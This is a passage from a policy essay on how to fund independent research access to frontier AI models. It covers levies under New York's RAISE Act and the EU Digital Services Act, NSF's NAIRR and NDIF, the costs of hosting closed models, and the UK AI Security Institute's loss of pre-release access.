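New York's RAISE Act is the first US law to charge frontier developers for their own oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law charges "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is open and that large developers must register by 1 January.

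The department assesses large developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the operating expenses of administering the Act, including direct and indirect costs. A developer that hasn't paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If it does, the office can, after a hearing, demand an amount equal to what it owes, on top of other penalties.

The Act doesn't say what base to use for calculating pro rata shares. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state budget for implementing the law at $10.4 million, to pay for IT systems and staff. If that were the amount to recover and five companies registered, equal shares would be about $2.1 million each. If the department divided that amount by group revenue between just the two companies in the earlier comparison, the conglomerate would owe $9.9 million and the AI company $0.5 million. The office could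 use its rulemaking power to settle the formula. The department has set formulas before, charging insurers largely according to their premiums and writing a separate regulation in 2023 for charging virtual-currency businesses.

RAISE Act 2.0, a proposed successor, could increase the number of payers. It would also cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on models within a three-year period, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. That would bring in heavily funded laboratories that sell little or nothing. They would owe almost nothing if the levy were based on revenue, but could owe a great deal if it were based on spending.

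As the Act stands, the assessment pays for administering its disclosure, incident reporting and registration obligations, and none of it goes to outside researchers. The closest thing to a research route is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Governor Hochul launched in November 2026. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that 80 researchers will test AI systems there. The center's funding does not come from the assessment. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes $55 million in donations and capital. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that the computing comes from Empire AI, a university consortium with about $340 million of public and $160 million of private money.

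The center will also help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. If DIGIT paid for that help, the payment would plausibly count as an operating expense, and levy money would reach university staff. Those staff would be working as evaluators on the regulator's question, and they would not gain any access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly.

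### The federal registration fee

The FRONTIER Act's fee is narrower. The act requires the Under Secretary for AI Security to collect fees from large frontier developers "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", and the subsection concerns only registration. The fees would cover processing disclosure statements and publishing a list of registered companies. Taxpayers would pay for licensing the independent verification organizations, reading their reports and investigating incidents. None of the fee money would go to researchers. A company that failed to pay would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, which could easily exceed the fee.

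The bill would probably also end New York's assessment. New York charges developers for the state's cost of administering disclosure and incident-reporting duties, and the bill's ban on new state obligations of this kind would leave the office almost nothing to charge for. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the state law could also face a challenge under a presidential executive order against state AI rules. A levy that funded research grants directly might be more likely to survive than one tied to disclosure, because paying it would not require developers to disclose anything. But developers would surely argue that a compulsory payment is itself a new obligation.

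### The EU supervisory fee

The EU fee has been running longest and has the most detailed formula. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge the very large online platforms and search engines that it supervises. The Commission estimates its supervision costs in advance and divides them according to each service's average monthly users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous financial year:

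charge = the smaller of (budget × users ÷ all users) and (0.05% × worldwide net income)

When the cap lowers one company's charge, the others make up the difference. With a budget of €45 million and three invented platforms, this works as follows:

| Platform | EU users | Share before the cap | Worldwide net income | Cap | Final charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 million | €10 million | Loss | €0 | €0 |
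| Y | 200 million | €20 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €35 million |
| Z | 150 million | €15 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €10 million |

Platform Y has fewer than half of the users but pays more than three quarters of the bill. Meta made this complaint about the real fee, objecting that companies reporting a loss paid nothing however many users they had. The Commission set out to raise about €45 million in the first year and charged Meta about €11 million.

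Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions charging them, on procedural grounds. The court held that the method for counting users, an essential part of the fee, should have been set out in a delegated act, a form of legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block, rather than in the individual decisions. It didn't strike down the fee itself, and it left the charges in place for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to correct the error. New York's statute leaves the whole formula open, so the state's officials would be safer writing it into a regulation before sending the first bill.

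The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act in August 2026, so OpenAI is in the group of payers. If OpenAI reported a net loss for the relevant year, its cap would be zero, and search engines and social networks would pay for its supervision. A levy on frontier developers that copied this cap could collect nothing from some of the companies it was designed to charge.

The Commission may use the fee only for its tasks under the Act, which don't include awarding research grants. Researchers benefit only indirectly, through the Commission's work on Article 40 data requests. The Commission can also buy outside studies to support its supervision, but it chooses what they examine.

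### Levies on audits and on grain

The US audit regulator has relied on a levy for two decades. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The levy, called an "accounting support fee", provides most of the board's budget. Listed companies pay it in proportion to their market value, though the smallest are exempt, and brokers and dealers have also paid a share since 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve the budget every year, which was about $400 million for 2025 and about $360 million for 2026.

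Thousands of companies pay the levy, so no single company can threaten the board's budget by leaving. The board's fines fund accounting scholarships, so it has no budgetary reason to fine firms. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the levy funds inspections of the auditors' work without removing the original conflict of interest.

The board's record is mixed. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones, but they show that levy-funded inspectors can publish findings that embarrass the industry. The levy didn't prevent leaks, however. Staff who left for the audit firm KPMG, and others who hoped to, passed it confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50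 million penalty to the SEC. A levy also can't stop Congress from closing the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work into the SEC, though the final budget law left this plan out.

Australian grain farming is a better guide to how a levy can pay for research. Growers pay roughly 1% of the value of their grain to the Grains Research and Development Corporation, a public body that commissions research from universities and others. The government adds public money, up to a limit linked to the value of the crop. In 2011 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended halving that limit because it thought the industry would have paid for much of the research anyway, but the government left the limit unchanged.

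Farmers accept this levy because better seeds and less disease raise their incomes. The research programme therefore follows their priorities. An AI levy could pay for some work that developers want, such as better methods for testing safeguards, but a study showing that a popular model deceives its users would hurt the company that helped pay for it. Developers would therefore have more reason than farmers to want a say over the topics, and a legislature would have more reason to refuse them one.

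### Proposals for pooled money in AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Its members fund it and the SEC oversees it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Hassabis's version as industry-funded and federally overseen. It would start with voluntary reviews of models before release, which could later become a condition for entering the market.

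Axios compares Hassabis's proposal with those of two rivals. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release from the start. Sam Altman wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Taxes on airline tickets and fuel supply most of the FAA's money, and governments fund the IAEA. Of the three proposals, only Hassabis's has the companies pay directly.

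FINRA charges brokers according to their gross income, the number of registered staff they employ and the trades they make, so a firm can't avoid the levy by reducing only one of them. An AI body could similarly base its levy on both development spending and group revenue. However, in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't use its fast-track procedure to expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body with the power to keep a model off the market would need a quick route to government review, or it would face similar lawsuits.

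Reviewing models before release is evaluators' work. A body like this could also commission open-ended research, much as other standards bodies do, but its members would be paying for certification and would probably see any other spending as taking money away from it.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. They worry mainly that assessors are small organisations that depend on the companies they assess, and they cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year. They compare this amount with the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. Foundations could also contribute.

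Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money. The fund would also set eligibility criteria, approve evaluation methods, rotate assessors who work with a single company, and give assessors a protected way to report interference. In the long run, they want accreditation, lower insurance premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, and clear liability for harm.

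This would remove much of the conflict described in the previous section, since a company couldn't drop an assessor it disliked. It could still stop contributing, because the fund has no legal force. Capital spending is also a poor base for contributions. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing, so a large part of the spending behind their models appears in the accounts of cloud companies. The spending definition in the FRONTIER Act would include that spending. Finally, a list of approved methods suits assessments that companies need to compare, but a researcher with a new question often needs a new method, and the fund would have to set aside separate money for such work.

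One pooled fund already pays outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The fund gives grants for research on the safety of advanced models. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran it at first. At $168,500 per project, $10 million would pay for about 59 projects. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding this fund as the first step towards the one they propose. The fund shows that competitors can pool research money without a law, but they have chosen to pool little, and applicants cannot require a developer to give them deep access.

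### Objections

A levy on frontier developers would have very few payers. If firm A in the first example closed or moved out of reach, B would owe $37.5 million and C $12.5 million, two and a half times their previous charges. Even with a stable membership, a change in costs can cause a sharp dispute. *MFAA demands Treasury explain broker CSLR levy surge* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that Australian mortgage brokers have demanded an explanation for a 1,067% rise in their sector's bill under a compensation scheme. A reserve worth a year's budget and a limit on yearly increases would help. One advantage of having few payers is that a regulator can check five sets of accounts far more closely than 5,000.

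The risk of capture is harder to answer. Axios reports that critics fear safety rules could entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle them. A levy can add to this risk by making a regulator protective of the companies that fund it. If three companies pay the whole budget, officials will hear from them constantly, and a company that threatens to leave the state also threatens the officials' salaries. Making the levy compulsory removes the bluntest form of pressure, which is withholding payment, and governance rules can reduce the rest. FINRA's rules require more public members than industry members on its board. A research levy could go further by barring payers from choosing projects while giving them a right to comment on the total budget. The KPMG case suggests that hiring matters too, so staff who allocate grants should wait a year or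 two before joining a developer.

Companies would pass some of the cost to customers, but the effect on prices would be small at the levy sizes under discussion. A $50 million levy on $100 billion of revenue is 0.05%, or one cent a month on a $20 subscription. A $1 billion levy would add 20 cents. Users arguably should pay for research into the safety of products they use, as airline passengers pay for aviation safety. The levy would be a more serious problem for a small developer with high compute and little revenue, like firm C, which can't raise its prices enough to cover the charge. Capping the charge as a share of revenue would protect such a firm but shift some of the cost to the others, as the EU fee does.

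Open-weight developers could make a good case for a discount. A company that publishes its weights gives every researcher the deepest form of access, and it earns less from the model because others can host it. A levy based on compute would charge it as much as a closed developer that offers researchers nothing. A credit for releasing weights would be reasonable, but a full exemption would be too generous. Researchers would still need money for hosting, and a company could publish an old model to avoid paying for its newest one. The RAISE Act gives no such credit, though it exempts Empire AI and accredited New York universities doing academic AI research.

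The levy would be hard to collect from some foreign developers. The RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, wherever their headquarters are. The state can press a foreign company that sells access to New York customers, because the company would lose those sales if it didn't pay. It has little leverage over a foreign laboratory that posts its weights online and has no assets in the United States. An American company that hosts those weights for paying customers doesn't owe the charge, because the definition excludes companies that only host or license other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Charging hosts would close the gap, but it would also raise the price of the models that academics without developer access depend on. While the levy is small, leaving out some foreign open-weight models is probably better than charging hosts.

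Governments also divert levies. New York collects a surcharge on phone bills meant for emergency services, and the Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly listed the state among those that spend part of such fees on other things. Lawmakers can make this harder by sending the money straight to a separate fund and naming its permitted uses. The EU does so with its supervisory fee, and the RAISE Act limits its assessment to the cost of administering the Act.

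The same restriction, though, prevents New York's office from funding independent studies, because the Act doesn't list research as a purpose. The legislature would have to add it, create a body to choose the projects, and require developers to give grant winners access. A tenth of the office's $10.4 million budget would pay for about six projects at the costs assumed here, so a levy of New York's present size could support a pilot but not a field of research.

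## Public computing resources and publicly hosted models

Governments already spend far more general tax revenue on computing for researchers than New York's levy could raise. The largest such program in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research at universities. Researchers propose their own projects, and taxpayers and technology companies share the cost.

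### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million center

In a 2020 law, Congress asked for a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF says the task force started work in June 2021 with 12 experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. Its final report, in January 2023, asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). The task force wanted one agency to run NAIRR, a steering committee of other agencies to set its strategy, and a single web portal where academics and students could find all its resources. Small businesses with federal funding could also use it, but only at limited levels and for research in the public interest.

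The task force's report budgeted $2.25 billion of the $2.6 billion for computing and other resources, and $55 million to $65 million a year for an organisation to run the scheme.

Russell Wald of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, wanted the plan to say more about which machines the government should pay for. His institute had calculated that federally owned computers in continuous use cost a seventh as much as commercial cloud credits for the same work. Because an owned machine costs the same even when idle, at that ratio it is cheaper than credits only if it is busy more than one hour in seven. Wald accepted that NAIRR might have to rely on cloud companies at first.

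Congress did not provide the money. Instead, NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and with companies and nonprofits that contributed resources. NSF and its partners give different figures for the pilot because they count different things at different dates. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run the scheme's next phase, reports over 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 after two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects, excluding educators. The first two figures imply that the pilot added about 22 teams and educators a month at first and about 42 a month in the following year.

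On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced it would run a new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, which is about an eighth of what the task force estimated NAIRR would cost to run. The center will operate the portal, support and train users, coordinate the companies and agencies that supply resources, and gradually take over the pilot's work.

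The $35 million award pays for a center to coordinate researchers' access to computing, but not for the computing. NSF's call for proposals stated that the center would not receive money to buy or operate the machines that researchers use, to do research itself, or to run competitions for choosing new resources. Other budgets pay for those.

Trade press has also claimed that NSF will add $400 million to NAIRR, but the confirmed figure is $35 million. NSF's announcement of the center doesn't mention $400 million, which would be surprisingly large, at more than a year and a half of awards from the office that houses NAIRR. That office made about 380 awards worth $249 million in fiscal 2025, according to slides from NSF (2026), though a new leadership-class supercomputer is funded from a separate account. NSF's *Super Intelligence*, which uses the government's new term for AI, puts the agency's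 yearly spending on the whole field at over $700 million, so the trade press may have confused a wider programme with NAIRR.

### What the companies contribute

The public share of the rest is hard to total because it is part of the budgets of existing supercomputers. The Department of Energy, for instance, promised time on its Summit supercomputer, since retired, and other agencies supplied datasets and expertise. The private share is easier to estimate because NSF lists what each partner committed during the pilot, and some partners gave a dollar value.

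| Partner | What it committed | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24 million of computing on its cloud service, plus software, training and support | $30 million |
| Microsoft | Credits for its Azure cloud, with access to OpenAI's models through Azure | $20 million |
| Datavant | Tools for linking health records without exposing patients | $2.6 million |
| Vocareum | Online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students | $2.4 million |
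| OpenAI | Model credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and model access or accounts for minority-serving colleges | Up to $1.25 million |
| Omidyar Network and a provider of privacy technology | Computing, staff time and cloud credits | Up to $1 million |

These come to about $57 million, and Nvidia and Microsoft account for 87% of it. Other partners stated quantities but not dollar values. Two offered a total of 1.1 million hours of chip time, worth about $3.3 million at the $3 hourly rate assumed earlier. Amazon's cloud business promised to support at least 20 projects.

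The donors set these values themselves, presumably at list price, which would be higher than their marginal cost. The list also shows commitments, which researchers may not have used in full. Even so, the companies that sell chips and cloud services clearly gave the most, while the two frontier developers with the most closed models gave very little. OpenAI's $1 million for safety, evaluation and societal research would pay for about 30 runs of the GPT-5.5 study of software bugs. Anthropic offered API access to 10 researchers working on climate change.

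In-kind contributions make the scheme cheap for taxpayers, but NSF can't reallocate them. If researchers ask for more model credits and fewer cloud servers, NSF can't use Nvidia's contribution to buy OpenAI credits, so it has to persuade OpenAI to give more.

In the best independent estimate of NAIRR's size, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) put its computing power at about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they consider too little for the country's research community. Renting that many chips all year at $3 an hour each would cost $131 million. If 900 teams shared them equally at the same time, each team would get between five and six. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an open-weight model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights. Teams don't all work at once, and some need very little, but an average share would not let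 a team run the largest open models on its own.

### How a researcher applies

A NAIRR allocation gives researchers time on shared computing resources rather than money. Under the pilot's rules, applicants must be researchers or educators at a US institution. Universities, nonprofits, government agencies and small businesses with federal grants qualify, but companies without federal funding do not.

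Applicants write a short proposal that explains the project, names the resources it needs and estimates the amount. Those who only want to test whether their code works can request a small start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months, while a full research allocation lasts up to a year. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), by Granted, a company that advises grant applicants, describes a monthly cycle, which would be much faster than an ordinary federal grant.

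Reviewers check that the project fits the programme, that the method is feasible and that the requested amount is reasonable. According to NSF's call for proposals, technical staff from partner companies also take a direct part in allocating what their companies contribute. A company that donates model credits therefore has some influence over who uses them, although NSF leads the scheme and oversees the process.

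Successful applicants receive computing time, cloud credits, datasets or model tokens. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists chips, training data, and "AI tokens and AI credits" from federal and commercial providers. Of the four costs, NAIRR covers computing and sometimes hosting. It doesn't cover salaries, so the university or another grant pays the researcher, including a doctoral student's stipend. Researchers on a three-year project have to apply again for more computing time. Nobody pays for a developer's staff to arrange deeper access, because NAIRR doesn't offer it.

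### Computing time is not access

Suppose a researcher receives 100,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost $300,000 to rent. With an open-weight model, they can use those hours to record activations, fine-tune the model or delete parts of it to see what breaks. They can do none of this with Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because the weights are on the developer's machines. The hours could only run software that sends prompts to the developer's API, which needs hardly any chip time and is paid for separately.

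The depth of access that NAIRR users get therefore depends on who made the model:

| Model | How NAIRR users reach it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | Download, with the training data and software | Everything, including how the developer trained the model |
| Meta's Llama and other open-weight models | Download and run on allocated chips | Weights, activations and fine-tuning |
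| OpenAI's models | Donated credits, or Microsoft's Azure service | What a customer gets: prompts, replies and any fine-tuning on sale |
| Anthropic's Claude | API access for a small group of climate researchers | Prompts and replies |

No commitment on NSF's list includes access to a closed model's weights or activations, or to a helpful-only version. One of NAIRR's four official goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security and trust", but it can support interpretability research only on open models.

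Open models are good enough for many questions. A researcher who wants to know how language models do arithmetic can study Llama, and others can check the result on the same weights ten years later. Open models are a poor substitute when the question is about a particular product, such as whether safety training removed a dangerous ability from a commercial assistant or only hid it.

### The proposal for structured access

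Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, researchers connected with the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, predicted this problem in 2022, before the task force had written its plan. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, they wrote that companies would increasingly refuse to let others download their best models, partly to make money from them and partly to prevent misuse. Academics would then need API access to those models as much as they needed chips. Their proposal builds on Shevlane's earlier idea of special research logins and adds a public body as an intermediary between companies and researchers.

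NAIRR would build a platform that gives researchers access to many models. It would host some models itself, and developers that wanted to keep control of theirs would host them and connect them to the platform. The API would support fine-tuning, interpretability work and comparisons between models. Researchers could spend their NAIRR computing budget on any model on the platform, including those on a company's servers, so public money would pay developers for the use of models they host.

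Most models would be easy to access, but to limit misuse, researchers would have to apply separately to use the riskiest ones and might face limits on what they could ask or change. NAIRR would also watch for suspicious use, such as generating large amounts of political content. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), a submission to the task force, similarly proposes that projects requesting more computing time pass more safety review, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable.

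The proposal rests partly on a cost estimate. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had needed less than $100 of computing. Giving $500 to each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States would have cost $9.5 million, about as much as training one large model at the time. This was a strong argument for paying for academics to use existing models instead of training their own.

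A study that sends 10,000 short prompts is still cheap, but $9.5 million would now pay for only 292 runs of the GPT-5.5 study of software bugs. Training costs have also risen, so paying for access is still better value than paying for training. But a public body could no longer give every doctoral student enough to study AI agents, and would have to choose among applicants.

Anderljung and colleagues recognised that getting companies to take part would be the hardest step. They suggested that NAIRR could pay developers, protect their intellectual property with strong security, and expect anyone who trained a model on NAIRR's computers to share it through the platform. They also hoped companies would see that the public trusts independently checked safety claims more, and cited Facebook and Twitter, which had recently opened interfaces for researchers, as examples. Twitter ended free access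 to its interface in 2023, after a change of owner, which shows that researchers planning a three-year project can't rely much on voluntary access. The proposal's only mandate concerned high-stakes models belonging to the government.

NAIRR has adopted a small part of this. Its users can spend donated tokens and credits on closed models, which resembles the second recommendation, but the companies decide how much to donate. A researcher with 100,000 chip-hours can't exchange them for Claude tokens. The new portal will bring computing, data and models together. The operations center's announced duties include integrating AI models, but not hosting them, paying developers for access or offering deep access to closed models. NSF hasn't said whether the GovAI proposal influenced it, and providing tokens alongside chips is an obvious enough idea that NSF could have reached it independently.

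### One running copy for many researchers

Outside NAIRR, NSF has funded something close to the proposed platform, but only for open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models and lets researchers examine their internals remotely. Northeastern University in Boston leads it with a $9 million NSF grant, and it uses chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

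In the experiment described at the start, a researcher copies one component's activations from one run into another. To do this remotely, the researcher writes a short program on a laptop with NNsight, a free software package from the same team. The program names the model, the two prompts, and the layer where the copying should happen. NNsight converts the program into a list of operations and sends it to the server, where the model is already loaded. The server processes the prompts, carries out each operation when the model reaches the named layer, and returns only the numbers the researcher asked to keep.

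Each researcher's changes apply only to a single request and leave the model's weights as they were, so dozens of people with unrelated questions can share one copy. Activations that would take days to download stay next to the chips that produced them, and the researcher receives a few hundred numbers instead.

NDIF's largest model in its early period was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. A host would have to rent 16 H100 chips to run it, which would cost about $420,000 a year at the assumed rate. If 100 research teams each ran their own copy, they would spend $42 million a year in total. If they shared one copy, each team would spend $4,200 a year, although they might have to queue when it was busy.

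The project's 2024 paper, *NNsight and NDIF*, presents the service as a way for academics to run experiments that otherwise only well-equipped laboratories could run. The service's users are mainly academics in interpretability. Anyone could use the smaller models after registering for a free key, but researchers had to apply to use the 405-billion-parameter version.

Researchers who share a hosted model can't fully retrain it, because that changes the weights and so requires a private copy. A team could still train a small add-on and apply it only to its own requests. The host also decides which models to keep loaded, so a researcher who wants an unpopular one has to find access elsewhere. The main limit is that NDIF can host only models that developers release. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, and much stronger closed models have appeared since.

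A developer could run the same kind of software on its own closed model and give researchers the third level of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The developer would have to limit how many activations each user could collect to protect the weights.

### Putting a closed model on public machines

A government might instead want to host a closed model itself, so that the developer couldn't switch it off. It would then need to protect the weights, which is hard to do on university supercomputers because thousands of people have accounts and run their own programs on them. A closed model would need separate servers that only a few administrators could access, records of everything that left the building, and probably a security guard.

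It would also need an answer to what happens if the weights leak. The expected yearly cost of a leak is:

probability of a leak in a year × value of the weights

The computing for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $208 million, according to the earlier calculation. If the chance of a leak were 1% a year, the expected loss would be about $2.1 million a year, roughly ten times the cost of renting eight H200 chips to run a trillion-parameter model. At 0.1%, the expected loss and the rental cost would be about equal. Both probabilities are guesses, and the $208 million understates the model's value because it leaves out research, staff, failed runs and the lead over competitors that a leak would destroy. But the calculation suggests that insurance could easily cost more than the chips.

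Developers would want the host to promise to compensate them for a leak. A federal agency generally can't, because the Antideficiency Act stops agencies from committing to payments of unknown size unless Congress allows it. State universities, such as the two that run NAIRR's operations center, often face similar limits under state law. Congress could settle this by capping the liability and paying part of it, as it did for nuclear power stations in 1957.

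The other kind of harm is misuse. If a researcher used a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, the victims might sue the developer, the university and the host, and courts have hardly begun to work out who should pay. Export restrictions can also shut out foreign students. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which essentially barred foreign users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A university hosting either model would have had to check the nationality of every account holder, in departments where many doctoral students come from abroad.

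Connecting a public portal to the developer's own servers avoids most of these problems. The developer keeps the weights and remains responsible for guarding them, and the public pays for the use. However, the developer can refuse an applicant, reduce the service or withdraw the model. For the most capable models, I think this arrangement is still the better choice, provided a law limits the grounds on which the developer can refuse applicants. Public hosting becomes much more attractive when a company has replaced a model and no longer sells it, because the weights are worth less to competitors. It would also let researchers repeat old experiments after the company had stopped running the model.

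### Other public schemes

Newer US programmes follow NAIRR's division of labour. NSF's regional AI hub programme will spend about $100 million on up to 10 partnerships of universities, companies and state governments. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and teacher training, while the partners are expected to pool their computing resources. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to help. Awards will run from $4 million to $12 million over five years, and full proposals were due on 4 November 2026, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). The largest award would average $2.4 million a year, so hubs will depend heavily on their partners for computing.

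SB 53, California's frontier-AI law, provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that has not yet been built. When the bill was still before the legislature, Nagar and Eaves pointed out that it gave no specifics and only set up a group to study the idea. The law that passed in September 2025 kept that approach. A consortium has to report on a design by 1 January 2027, and the provision takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money. The law also places transparency duties on frontier developers, but it doesn't require them to put models on CalCompute.

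Europe's scheme has the largest public budget of those covered here. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers and shares them among European countries, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, or €1 billion a year. Nagar and Eaves report that researchers use the machines free of charge and that companies may use them if they publish their results. EuroHPC has added a programme of "AI Factories", with nine new supercomputers that should triple its AI capacity. Like a NAIRR allocation, this computing does not let researchers look inside closed American models.

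### Money that depends on next year's budget

The EU sets its budget seven years at a time, so EuroHPC's users have some idea of what will exist in 2027, while Congress funds NSF one year at a time. For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting NSF by more than half, and a House subcommittee proposed cutting the agency's $8.75 billion budget by 20%, according to R&D World's May 2026 article *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'*. Congress had largely rejected similar cuts the year before.

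A 20% cut to NSF's budget would be $1.75 billion, or 250 times the operations center's yearly cost, so NSF could protect the center if it wanted to. The supercomputers that NAIRR users share and the grants that pay users' salaries cost much more. NSF made about 8,800 new research grants in fiscal 2025, down from 11,000 the year before, and has cancelled or suspended roughly 1,400 grants since early 2025. A team could keep its computing allocation but lose the grant that pays the people who would use it.

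NAIRR's legal position is also weak. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, the pilot was originally due to end in January 2026, but NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. However, MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, and that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to give it one. NSF will review NAIRR's operations center after two years, and further funding depends on NSF's priorities, the center's performance and the availability of money.

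A statute would make NAIRR harder to close, but it wouldn't guarantee its funding, since Congress can authorise a programme and then appropriate no money for it. Industry contributions aren't much more reliable, because a partner can stop giving whenever it is short of chips or no longer wants to help. A levy would be a steadier source of funding than either appropriations or industry contributions.

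### A public budget without a right of access

Governments also fund their own evaluators, which removes the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its reviewer. The leading example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which started in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. But the institute relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release, and in September 2026 two of its most important partners released models that it may not have seen.

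On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without giving it to the institute. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

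Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on the same day. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from the institute until US officials had finished testing, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an unnamed US official who said the reason was "Because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

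*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a report in *The Telegraph* that the White House had reversed its position by 11 October. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name them all. According to *The Indian Express*, he cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

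British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and the episode seems to have lasted only a few weeks. More money would not have shortened it, because the institute had to wait for a foreign government to change its mind. It had to wait even though it had the staff, the experience and good relations with both companies, all of which university researchers lack.

A legal right to access would have helped, but perhaps less than it first appears. Britain could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model there and fine developers that refuse, much as the EU can now demand access under the AI Act. A company that wants British customers would have a strong reason to comply. But Mythos 5.1 wasn't on general sale in Britain, and such a rule gives a company little reason to hand over a model it keeps at home. If the US government forbade the transfer,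 the company would have to break US law or leave the British market.

The United States has more power because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. Congress could require them to accept NAIRR allocations as payment for research access, including access to activations, even for models they don't sell. At list price, 100 studies the size of the GPT-5.5 example would cost $3.25 million a year, a little under half of what NSF pays for the operations center. Deeper access would cost more, mostly for the developer's staff and security, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers or the developer paid for them.

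## How the payer affects which research is done

Whoever pays for research access can influence which studies are done, even without changing their results. A company can approve some projects and reject others. High access fees can stop the projects that need the most data, and a review panel can favor medical applications over the study of language models. Few people have measured these effects in AI research, so most of the evidence comes from drug trials, social media and academic computing.

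### Company-funded drug trials

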